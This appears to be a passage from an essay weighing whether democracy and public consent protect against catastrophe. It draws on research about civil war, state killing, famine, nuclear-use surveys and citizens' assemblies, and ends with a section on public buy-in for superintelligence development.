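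In *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War*, Vreeland (2008) objected that the Polity scale already counts some political violence. One of its categories covers competition that is "intense, hostile, and frequently violent", and countries placed there tend to score near the middle. Suppose 50 dictatorships have identical institutions, but factions in ten of them have begun to fight. Five of those ten later have a civil war, compared with one of the other 40. If coders give the ten middling scores because of the fighting, anocracies will seem to have a 50% rate of civil war and dictatorships only 2.5%. When Vreeland removed the affected parts of the index, the link between middling scores and civil war disappeared.

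His objection is mainly about anocracies, and later studies using other measures still find that full democracies have fewer civil conflicts. *Revisiting democratic civil peace* (Bartusevičius and Skaaning, 2018) sorted regimes from 1817 to 2006 by the kind of elections they held. Countries with fully free electoral competition had the lowest risk of civil conflict. Autocracies that held elections, even one-party ones, were more peaceful than those that held none, so the harshest regimes didn't look especially safe. *Democracy, Democratization, and Civil War* (Krishnarajan, Møller and colleagues, 2016) found that risk fell steadily as elections became cleaner, and that the inverted U came from freedoms such as speech and assembly.

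But elections may reduce the risk of civil war only where other institutions also constrain leaders. Fjelde, Knutsen and Nygård (2020), in *Which institutions matter?*, distinguish the limits that the population places on leaders from those that parliaments, courts and rival elites impose. Both kinds reduced the risk of civil war, but the effect was clear only in countries that had both. Without a capable parliament or independent courts, freer and fairer elections made no difference. One reason may be that a leader who promises rebels a share of power can break that promise once they disarm, unless someone else can enforce it.

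Democracies are richer on average, and most civil wars break out in poor countries. James Fearon and David Laitin's *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003) found no significant protective effect of democracy between 1945 and 1999 after controlling for income. War can also make countries less democratic. Benmelech and Monteiro's *War and Democratic Backsliding* (2026) estimates that the outbreak of a conflict causes a large fall in democracy that continues for nearly a decade and doesn't reverse. It finds this effect in civil wars but not in wars between states. Countries with a history of civil war would therefore look less democratic even if democracy had never prevented one. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring institutions in the year before a war starts, but a government may begin arresting its opponents well before that.

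Basedau (2026) reviewed 66 statistical comparisons of countries and concluded that democracy has a modest pacifying effect, strongest in durable liberal democracies. *Democracy as a Security Asset* (Merkel, 2026) rates the evidence that established democracies have fewer civil wars as "strong". The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, which promotes democracy abroad, commissioned that review. The two conclusions are compatible because evidence for a modest effect can be strong.

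### The years after a transition

A first free election doesn't make a country a durable liberal democracy. Burundi elected Melchior Ndadaye, its first Hutu president, in June 1993. Officers from the army, which the Tutsi minority dominated, killed him in October, and about 300,000 people died in the civil war that followed.

Burundi was an extreme case, but the early years are often dangerous. *Changing lanes or stuck in the middle* finds that anocracies are most likely to have a civil war soon after they form. Hegre, Ellingsen and colleagues also found more violence after political change in either direction, although anocracies remained more dangerous than other regimes even after they had time to settle.

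*Breaking bad or making amends?* follows 160 countries from 1919 to 2021 and compares those that democratised with those that didn't over the same years. Minor conflict, such as strikes and protests, fell substantially after democratisation and kept falling. Major conflict, such as revolutions and assassinations, also declined, but the decline became statistically significant only after more than a decade. Democratising a state may therefore be too slow to protect people from a danger expected within five years.

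In *The Domestic Democratic Peace in the Middle East*, Abulof and Goldman found that democracy made countries in the Middle East and North Africa *more* prone to civil conflict. The region has had so few democracies that two or three countries could produce this result, but the finding is still a reason not to expect the average effect everywhere.

### Mass killing by governments

R. J. Rummel used the word *democide* for the killing of people by governments outside combat. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that democide killed 169,198,000 people in the twentieth century up to 1987. He attributed about 2 million of these deaths, a little over 1%, to democracies, and most of those victims were foreigners.

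Rummel attributed 61,911,000 deaths to the Soviet Union, but nobody could count them that accurately. He collected high and low estimates from published sources and chose a figure between them, so inflated sources could raise his totals. The historian Timothy Snyder, drawing on archives opened after the Soviet collapse, estimated in 2011 that Stalin's regime deliberately killed about 6 million people, or 9 million including foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps. Snyder counted only Stalin's years, but that can't explain most of the gap.

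Rummel later raised his world total to 262 million. He added 38 million deaths in China and 50 million in the colonies, where he had previously counted 870,000. Several colonial powers were democracies at home. If democracies were responsible for 4% of the added colonial deaths, the number of killings attributed to them would double from 2 million to 4 million.

Even after large corrections to the estimated death tolls, no established democracy has killed nearly as many people under its rule as Hitler, Stalin or Mao did. But these few regimes account for so many of the deaths that we can learn little from the totals about ordinary dictatorships, most of which never commit mass murder.

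Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or *politicide*, the mass murder of people for their politics, followed in 35 of them (28%). Crises in autocracies were about three and a half times as likely to lead to mass murder as crises in democracies. An ideology that excluded part of the population also increased the risk, as did a past genocide and a ruling elite drawn mainly from an ethnic minority. Because Harff looked only at countries already in crisis, her estimate leaves out any protection that democracy gives by preventing crises.

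Some of Harff's results have held up poorly. *New Lessons Learned?* (Hazlett 2011) tested her model on more than ten years of new data and found that it didn't produce a usable forecast without adjustment. Hazlett's revised model cast doubt on two of the warning signs, past genocide and the ethnicity of the elite. *Recoding and Reassessing the Ethnicity of Elites* (2015) also disputes her claim about minority elites.

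The role of autocracy in genocide has more support. *Why Genocide Occurs* (2016) compares 139 cases to find combinations of conditions sufficient for genocide. It identifies the combination of autocracy, an elite whose ethnicity matters politically, and either an exclusionary ideology or political upheaval. Autocracy alone wasn't sufficient. The finding doesn't show that democracies are safe, because other combinations could also lead to genocide.

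### Torture, prison and censorship

Many governments that never commit mass murder still torture or imprison their critics. In *State Repression and the Domestic Democratic Peace* (2007), Christian Davenport analyzed such repression in 137 countries between 1976 and 1996. He separated *voice*, the public's power to choose and remove leaders, from *veto*, the power of legislatures and other bodies to block them. Both were associated with less repression, but voice more strongly, especially for torture and killing. Violent conflict weakened this protection.

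Partial reforms may achieve little. In *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights* (2004), Davenport and David Armstrong found that democracy had no discernible effect on repression among the less democratic of 147 countries. Repression began to fall only once a country had passed a fairly high threshold of democracy. They didn't find an inverted U, in which anocracies repress people more than autocracies do. Jones and Lupu (2018), in *Is There More Violence in the Middle?*, estimated the shape of the curve from the data. They also found no support for anocracies being more repressive, but some support for minor civil conflict being more common there.

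Democracies are less repressive partly by definition. Many measures of democracy include freedom of speech or association, so a country that jails journalists gets a lower democracy score. The results for torture and political murder are more informative, because a government could commit both and still hold free elections.

### Colonies, settlers and citizens without votes

France was a democracy when it fought to keep Algeria from 1954 to 1962. Its army tortured suspects and moved about 2 million villagers into camps. In 1956 the French National Assembly voted 455 to 76 to give the government special powers there. Algeria had received its own assembly in 1947, but half the seats went to an electorate of mainly European settlers, who were about a tenth of the population.

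Democracies have also failed people at home. Between 1882 and 1968, mobs in the United States lynched more than 3,400 Black people. The Polity scale gives the country its top score for most of that period, although Southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting. Local juries hardly ever convicted the killers, and Southern senators used the filibuster, a rule meant to restrain majorities, to block federal laws against lynching. Sheriffs could also let mobs commit violence that the sheriffs couldn't openly commit themselves. *Political violence in democracies*, which introduces 14 studies of such violence, lists avoiding accountability among the strategies of violent actors.

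The Voting Rights Act of 1965 allows a more direct test of whether the vote protects people. In *The Franchise, Policing and Race*, Giovanni Facchini, Brian Knight and Cecilia Testa (2020) found that Black arrest rates fell after the Act in covered counties where many Black people gained the vote. White arrest rates showed no such pattern. The fall came mainly from minor offences, where police have the most discretion, and from arrests by sheriffs, who have to win elections. Much else changed in the South in the 1960s, but those changes wouldn't obviously have affected elected sheriffs more than appointed police chiefs.

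In *The Dark Side of Democracy* (2005), the sociologist Michael Mann argues that majority rule can itself encourage ethnic cleansing. Democracy means rule by the people, and politicians may define "the people" as one ethnic group. If two groups claim the same territory, the larger can then treat the smaller as an obstacle to self-government. Mann thinks that the danger is greatest while countries are democratising, and that stable democracies rarely carry out ethnic killings of their own citizens.

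His argument is strongest for settler societies, where he thinks settlers with more control over their government tended to be more murderous. California's first constitution generally limited the vote to white men. Its governor told the legislature in 1851 to expect a war of extermination against Native people, and the state paid for militias to fight it. According to the historian Benjamin Madley, the Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1873. Disease and hunger caused many of the deaths, but he counts at least 9,000 killings.

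Mann's argument is weaker for Nazi Germany or Rwanda in 1994, since neither was a democracy when its government began the genocide. He treats such cases as failed or perverted attempts at democracy, which uses the term too loosely. The cases do support his warning about how leaders define "the people", which is also consistent with Harff's results on exclusionary ideology.

Exclusion can lead to war as well as persecution. *Polarization, Horizontal Inequalities and Violent Civil Conflict* examines 36 developing countries from 1986 to 2004 and finds that social inequality *between* groups was associated with more civil conflict.

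Democracy has tended to protect the people it includes. For global risks, that leaves out foreigners and future people. If a parliament approved a scheme to cool the planet, they would have no more power over that parliament than Algerian villagers had over the French Assembly.

### Sen on famine

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen claims that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He had earlier argued that people often starve because they can't afford food, even when there is enough of it. In 1943 up to 3 million people died in Bengal, then under British rule. By Sen's calculation, the food supply was about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime inflation had pushed the price of rice beyond what rural labourers could afford.

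A government can usually prevent such a famine by paying people to do public works so they can buy food. Sen argues that democracies do this because a free press tells officials and the public that people are going hungry, and the next election gives politicians a reason to respond. Famines rarely kill more than a tenth of a population, so the victims can't win an election by themselves and need other voters to care about them.

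China's famine of 1958–61, which killed perhaps 30 million people, shows what can happen without a free press or opposition parties. Local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and no newspaper could contradict them. Sen reports that at one point the government believed it had 100 million more tonnes of grain than it did. Its disastrous policies continued for three years, and no opposition party could campaign against them.

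Bad harvests alone don't explain which countries have famines. Sen compared food production in four African countries between 1979–81 and 1983–84.

| Country | Fall in food production | Famine |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan | 11–12% | Yes |
| Ethiopia | 11–12% | Yes |
| Botswana | 17% | No |
| Zimbabwe | 38% | No |

Botswana and Zimbabwe held contested elections and organised relief, while Sudan and Ethiopia were dictatorships. But Ethiopia was also fighting a civil war, which obstructed relief and destroyed crops, so comparing these four countries can't isolate the effect of elections.

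*The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, 2002) provides a better test by comparing 16 Indian states under the same constitution between 1958 and 1992. After bad harvests, state governments gave out more food where more people read newspapers. A 1% rise in circulation was associated with a 2.4% rise in public food distribution and a 5.5% rise in spending on disaster relief. Closer elections and higher turnout were also associated with more help. States with many readers may differ in other ways, but the comparison tests both parts of Sen's explanation.

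Critics have found cases that challenge Sen's claim. He praises the response to a drought in the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, when public works employed 5 million people at their peak. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna later estimated that the drought still caused more than 100,000 extra deaths. In Malawi in 2002, hundreds and perhaps thousands of people starved under an elected government whose officials had sold the national grain reserve. Using the famine itself as proof that Malawi's democracy wasn't functioning would make Sen's claim true by definition. A safer claim is that democracies have far fewer and smaller famines.

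The Irish famine of 1845–52 again shows the importance of inclusion. About a million people died while Ireland sent 105 members to the parliament in London, and newspapers reported the starvation in detail. But fewer than one in 50 Irish people could vote, and most members of parliament answered to voters in Britain.

Sen also stresses that democracy has done much less about chronic hunger. He and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India had about 3.9 million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's death rate. Over eight years, those extra deaths equalled the toll of China's great famine. In India's national health survey of 2019–21, 35.5% of children under five were still too short for their age, a sign of long-term undernourishment. Children weakened by poor food rarely make the news, whereas a famine is a sudden event that reporters can photograph and the opposition can blame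 on someone.

The risk of an unprecedented catastrophe is even less visible than chronic hunger. Sen's explanation therefore gives more reason to expect democracies to respond well to warnings voters can see, such as a failed harvest or a first outbreak, than to expect them to prevent such a catastrophe.

### Votes, courts, newspapers and associations

A programme to prevent catastrophes could copy some parts of democracy without the rest, so it matters which parts are effective. Researchers disagree about which parts prevent civil war. Davenport argued, as The World (2021) recounts, that institutions that let ordinary people tell leaders what they want do more to prevent it than institutions that empower only elites. Fjelde and colleagues built on his argument and found that parliaments and courts matter more, but that having both kinds of institution works best. A World Bank article on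 preventing wars from restarting also finds the largest benefit from courts and legislatures that can restrain the executive, and suggests that they could help in non-democracies too.

Davenport's evidence suggests that voting matters most in limiting repression, while Sen's explanation of how democracies prevent famine depends on both the press and elections. This research has paid less attention to civil society, the associations people form independently of the state. For wars between states, however, Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell find in *Civil Society and the Democratic Peace* that scholars have somewhat overstated the independent role of elections, and that elections and civil society restrain governments most when they work together.

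A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses could adopt some of these safeguards without holding a vote. It could publish its accidents and risk estimates, open its meetings to local groups, and let an independent board stop an experiment even if the director objects. The board would need that power because courts and parliaments that can't restrain a leader seem to achieve little. Publishing alone would probably achieve less. In 1943 Ian Stephens, an editor in Calcutta, defied official pressure and printed photographs of people starving in the streets. His campaign helped force the authorities to act, but people had already been starving for months, and they had no vote for the government in London.

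## Whether citizens restrain dangerous measures when they are asked

A free press can stop a dangerous measure only if enough of its readers object. Cremer and Kemp expect that they will, arguing that citizens are often more averse to risk than their governments and citing polls in which few people support using nuclear weapons. But most people who reject nuclear weapons in general have never had to choose between using one and losing thousands of their country's soldiers, and surveys that present this choice get very different answers.

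### From a general question to a war

For *Millennials on War* (2020), the International Committee of the Red Cross surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 20 to 35 in 16 countries, and 84% said that using nuclear weapons in war was never acceptable. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, report a similar result for Italian adults of all ages. Of 802 respondents, 81% thought nuclear weapons were fundamentally different from conventional ones and always wrong to use, while 10% thought their use might sometimes be appropriate.

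Battistelli and Farruggia then asked the 81% for their reasons. Only 18% said that using the weapons would be illegal or immoral in itself. The rest pointed to consequences, most often harm to civilians, but also retaliation, the precedent it would set and damage to the environment. People who object for these reasons might change their minds if somebody told them the alternative was worse.

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether Americans would oppose a nuclear strike. Respondents read a mock news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a Syrian laboratory. The president could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and both would kill the same number of civilians. When both had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional missiles had only a 45%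 chance, about 51% did. Those who still objected mostly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave a representative sample of Americans a scenario resembling the decision to bomb Hiroshima in August 1945. The respondents, surveyed in July 2015, read that Iran had attacked a US warship and that Congress had declared war. According to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, 10,000 American soldiers had already died in the scenario, and marching on Tehran would kill 20,000 more. The president could instead bomb an Iranian city to try to force a surrender. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, by the same researchers, reports that 56% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to continuing the invasion. Among respondents who read about a conventional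 attack with the same death toll, 67% preferred the attack.

Another group read that the nuclear strike would kill 2 million civilians. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* explains that slightly fewer than half preferred the strike, but just over 59% said they would support a president who ordered it. The often-quoted claim that 60% of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranians comes from the second figure. The gap between the two figures may be more worrying for Cremer and Kemp's fail-safe than either figure, because it suggests that some people who wouldn't choose an extreme measure would still back a leader who did.

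Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that women were as willing as men to use the bomb, and more willing in some versions of the survey. This counts against the argument that women's votes made democracies more peaceful. Sagan thinks women usually oppose wars because they want to protect people close to them, and that the same instinct leads them to favour the bomb when the alternative is losing American soldiers. Most supporters of the nuclear strike also said the Iranian people were partly responsible because they hadn't overthrown their government.

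Americans aren't unusual in this respect. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) compared the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Respondents read that terrorists in Libya were preparing a chemical attack that would kill about 3,000 people in the respondents' own capital. A conventional strike had a 45% chance of preventing the attack and a nuclear strike 90%, and either would kill 2,700 people. In each country, a majority or close to one would support using nuclear weapons when they were more effective, though support fell as civilian deaths rose. Israelis were the most willing to use them and the British the least.

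If the terrorists were otherwise certain to succeed, neither strike would save lives on balance. The nuclear strike would kill 2,700 people and leave a 10% chance of 3,000 more deaths, for an expected total of 3,000, the same as doing nothing. The conventional strike would also kill 2,700 but leave a 55% chance of 3,000 more deaths, for an expected total of 4,350. The nuclear strike would mainly change whose citizens died. Cremer and Kemp suggest that voters reject catastrophic measures out of self-interest, which does not protect people in another country.

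### What the critics found

Some critics think these experiments exaggerate support by giving people only terrible options. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated part of the Iran study with 2,500 Americans and varied how they asked the question. OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* reports the results. When people had to lean towards either the ground war or a strike on the city, 57% leaned towards the strike. This fell to 46% when the researchers first asked about the ethics of attacking civilians. When another group could say in their own words what they would do as president, 34% chose the strike. Nearly half rejected both options, and many suggested negotiating, withdrawing or bombing only military targets.

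Sagan and Valentino's own data support this. When they offered a diplomatic settlement that left Iran's supreme leader unpunished but without political power, about as many people chose it as chose the nuclear strike on 100,000 civilians, according to The Journalist's Resource. Much of the apparent support for the bomb therefore came from people who would have preferred something else. Still, a third of Carpenter and Montgomery's respondents favored killing 100,000 civilians even when they were not forced to choose.

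About 80% of Carpenter and Montgomery's respondents knew that international law forbids targeting civilians. Of these, 45% preferred the strike, compared with 72% of those who got the law wrong. People who know the law may differ in other ways, so teaching it might not change as many minds. The effect of asking about ethics first is better causal evidence, because the researchers decided who would get that question.

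The two sides have also read the same survey in opposite ways. After a 2019 study of a possible war with North Korea, Sagan's team wrote of "a shocking willingness to support the killing of enemy civilians". On the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2019), Carpenter replied that 77% of respondents had opposed killing civilians, whether with nuclear or conventional bombs, and called this reassuring.

Benoît Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland objected that *Kettles of Hawks* contradicts several polls showing strong opposition to nuclear use in the same countries. Battistelli and Farruggia answer that both kinds of survey can be accurate, because a general question measures a detached opinion while a scenario measures a more emotional attitude. That is plausible, but it leaves open which would prevail in a crisis. Dill and colleagues argue that a survey arouses less emotion than a real war, so their figures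 may be too low. Carpenter and Montgomery expect political leaders, non-governmental groups and international organisations to bring up law and morality in a real debate, which would make their lower figures the better guide. They could be right about a war that lasted months, but there would be no time for a debate if a president ordered a strike within minutes.

In all these studies, support depends on who writes the list of options and how likely each option seems to work. In wartime, governments usually write the list and influence how likely each option seems to work. Nobody asked the American public before the bombing of Hiroshima, and 85% approved when pollsters asked afterwards. By 2015, only 46% thought it had been right.

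### A real war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. NPR's *Poll* (2026) found a few days later that Americans opposed the military action by 56% to 44%, with 59% of women and 52% of men opposed. This war is only loosely comparable to the one in Sagan and Valentino's story, in which Iran struck first and thousands of Americans had died. But the poll does show that the public won't support just any war with a country it regards as an enemy.

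Public opposition didn't end the war, however. A CBS News poll found that people overwhelmingly thought Congress would need to approve military action, and the bombing began the day after the poll's interviews ended. The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war* reported in July that approval had been below 40% since the war began. In late September, YouGov's *Deal or annihilation?* (2026) still found no consensus on how to end the war.

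Americans had doubts about their president's judgement before the war too. In AP's *What Americans think about Trump’s judgment on military force* (2026), only about three in ten said they had high trust in his decisions on using nuclear weapons. But the president can order a nuclear attack without asking anyone, so their distrust could restrain him only if he feared the political consequences.

### Too much caution

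A public that refuses dangerous measures may also refuse useful ones. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge a common complaint that citizens are far too afraid of genetically modified crops and nuclear power. They reasonably take this fear as a sign that people don't ignore catastrophic risk, but too much caution can also cause deaths.

Hannah Ritchie's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (2020) estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths for each terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, even including Chernobyl and Fukushima. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed eight reactors and set a deadline for the rest. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) estimates that replacing nuclear power largely with fossil fuels led to about 1,100 more deaths a year. In Italy,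 voters decided directly in a referendum three months after Fukushima, and about 94% voted against a return to nuclear power.

Average death rates don't prove these voters wrong, since someone might accept more deaths from pollution to avoid even a small chance of having to abandon a whole region for decades. But probably few voters compared the two, because the people killed by pollution can't be identified, while evacuations are shown on television. Public opinion can also change after a decision has become hard to reverse. When Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% thought the decision was wrong.

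In 2017 South Korea gave a citizens' panel time to learn about nuclear power before deciding whether to finish two half-built reactors. The new president, Moon Jae-in, who had campaigned against nuclear power, suspended work on them and promised to accept the panel's verdict. At first about 37% of the 471 participants wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to scrap them and 36% were undecided. After weeks of study and a three-day meeting, 59.5% voted to finish them, though a smaller majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. The government resumed construction. The result suggests that some of the public's caution came from lack of information, but construction had already cost a great deal, which gave the panel a reason to continue that wouldn't apply to a new plant.

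### How a citizens' assembly works

The Korean panel resembled a citizens' assembly, the kind of body Cremer and Kemp want to consult about catastrophic risks. Organisers differ in the details, but most follow these steps:

1. They invite thousands of people, chosen at random from addresses or telephone numbers.
2. From those who accept, they draw a smaller group that matches the population in age, sex, region and education, and sometimes in opinions about the subject.
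3. The members, who usually receive a payment, hear from experts and interest groups and question them.
4. They discuss the evidence in small groups, with facilitators who try to stop anyone from dominating, and draft recommendations.
5. The whole assembly votes on the drafts.

The second step can't remove every bias. If only 5% of people accept the invitation, organisers can choose the right number of young women from rural areas, but those women will probably be more interested in politics than their neighbours who declined. Including opinions in the quotas helps with the biases that organisers have thought to measure.

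Discussion can also make people more extreme. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) describes an experiment in Colorado in which David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put liberals from one city and conservatives from another into separate small groups to discuss subjects including a climate treaty. The liberals became more favourable to the treaty and the conservatives more hostile. A citizens' assembly tries to avoid this by mixing people who disagree. A panel of only people who already feared extinction, or only people who dismissed the risk, would have the same problem as the Colorado groups.

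### The French climate convention

President Emmanuel Macron set up the Citizens' Convention for Climate after a planned rise in fuel tax provoked the "yellow vest" protests. Its 150 randomly selected members met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. The government asked them how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations.

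The members made 149 proposals, including compulsory insulation of homes and a crime of ecocide, meaning severe destruction of nature. Macron immediately rejected three: a tax on dividends, a lower motorway speed limit, and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministers and parliament weakened many others. The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. The law also made ecocide a lesser offence instead of a crime. A referendum on adding environmental protection to the constitution never happened, because the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the wording. In February 2021, the members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

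The 150 citizens had a say, but the president and parliament could still refuse their proposals. Some of those refusals may have been closer to what the wider public wanted. About 60% of the members had voted for the lower speed limit, while a poll at the time found that roughly three-quarters of French people opposed it. The members had heard months of evidence that the rest of the public had not. The public was probably ill-informed to some extent, and the members probably no longer fully represented it. Cremer and Kemp's proposal to follow an assembly with a wider vote would have exposed this disagreement and might well have defeated the speed limit. The members themselves asked for referendums only on ecocide and the constitutional changes.

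### An assembly for the world

The Global Assembly of 2021 came closer to including everyone affected by climate change. Its organisers, a network of researchers and civil-society groups, drew 100 places at random, giving densely populated places a better chance. Local organisations recruited several candidates near each place, and a second lottery chose 100 members who roughly matched the world's population in sex, age, education and views on climate change. About a third came from India and China. They met online for 68 hours with interpreters, and local hosts provided internet connections for members who had none.

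At the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November, the assembly presented a declaration calling for governments to fairly share the burden of cutting emissions, for a legal right to a clean and healthy environment, and for a law against ecocide. The UN Secretary-General had welcomed the project, but no government had promised to act on its conclusions, and the declaration had little visible effect on the negotiations. The assembly's members could not block anything that governments agreed in Glasgow.

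A global assembly of 100 people is a very small sample of almost 8 billion. If every person on Earth had an equal chance of selection, a country of 10 million would have only about a 12% chance of having any member, and a view held by 1% of humanity would be missing more than a third of the time. Defenders can reply that an assembly is meant to find proposals that very different people will accept after hearing one another, not to measure opinion as a poll does. That is a good reason to trust it with drafting proposals, but not to treat its vote as the vote of humanity. Running several assemblies separately would be a useful check, because a recommendation that appeared in only one of them might be due to who happened to attend.

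### Who sets the question

Organisers choose the subject, the experts and the order in which members hear them, and the nuclear surveys show how much such choices can matter. The French members could decide how to meet a climate target but not whether it was worth the cost. They largely left out nuclear power, which supplied about 70% of France's electricity. The danger that organisers' choices skew the result would be greater with existential risk, because a small community produces most of the research. An assembly that heard only from Bostrom and his colleagues might accept surveillance that it would have rejected after hearing from historians of the Soviet Union.

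Supporters of assemblies point out that someone also has to write referendum questions and parliamentary agendas. They recommend letting opposing groups choose some of the experts, publishing all the evidence, and allowing members to call witnesses and add subjects. Members can also depart from organisers' expectations. The French convention chose not to reopen the question of the carbon tax, although many economists favour one.

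The objection about power is harder to answer. Governments can use an advisory assembly to look democratic while following only the advice they like, but a binding assembly lets a few hundred unelected people rule over everyone else. South Korea avoided part of this problem by promising in advance to follow a panel on one narrow question about two reactors. Such a promise would be harder to keep for a programme that would cost trillions or change how everyone lives.

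No well-known citizens' assembly has had to decide on the extreme measures that worry Cremer and Kemp, such as a nuclear strike or surveillance of an entire population. The closest evidence may be that support for bombing the Iranian city fell from 57% to 46% after people answered a question about ethics. A few weeks of discussion in an assembly could reduce support much further, or convince members that the danger justified the bombing. Most climate assemblies have recommended doing more than governments planned, so deliberation doesn't always make people more cautious about intervention.

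### Public consent and artificial intelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely. Tens of thousands of people signed, including leading AI researchers. Requiring public buy-in gives the public a veto in principle, but the statement doesn't specify which public should decide or how to measure its consent.

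The institute also published a survey of 2,000 American adults. About 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. An organisation with a position on the subject commissioned the survey, but Gallup had found something similar earlier that year, when 80% of Americans preferred rules for AI safety even if they slowed development. Neither survey asked about the hardest case, in which a hostile country is about to build superintelligence first. Answers might be very different then, just as support for a nuclear strike rose when the conventional missiles seemed likely to fail.

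Companies have consulted people about narrower matters. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, then compared their judgements with its written rules for how the models should behave. It changed some rules and declined to change others. Participants could influence what the models said but not whether OpenAI built more powerful ones, and OpenAI kept the final decision on both.

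On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Days later, Gizmodo reported that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The accord is voluntary, so the companies could have refused to sign it, and no court can make them keep to it. It gives the public no vote on whether the companies should build superintelligence.
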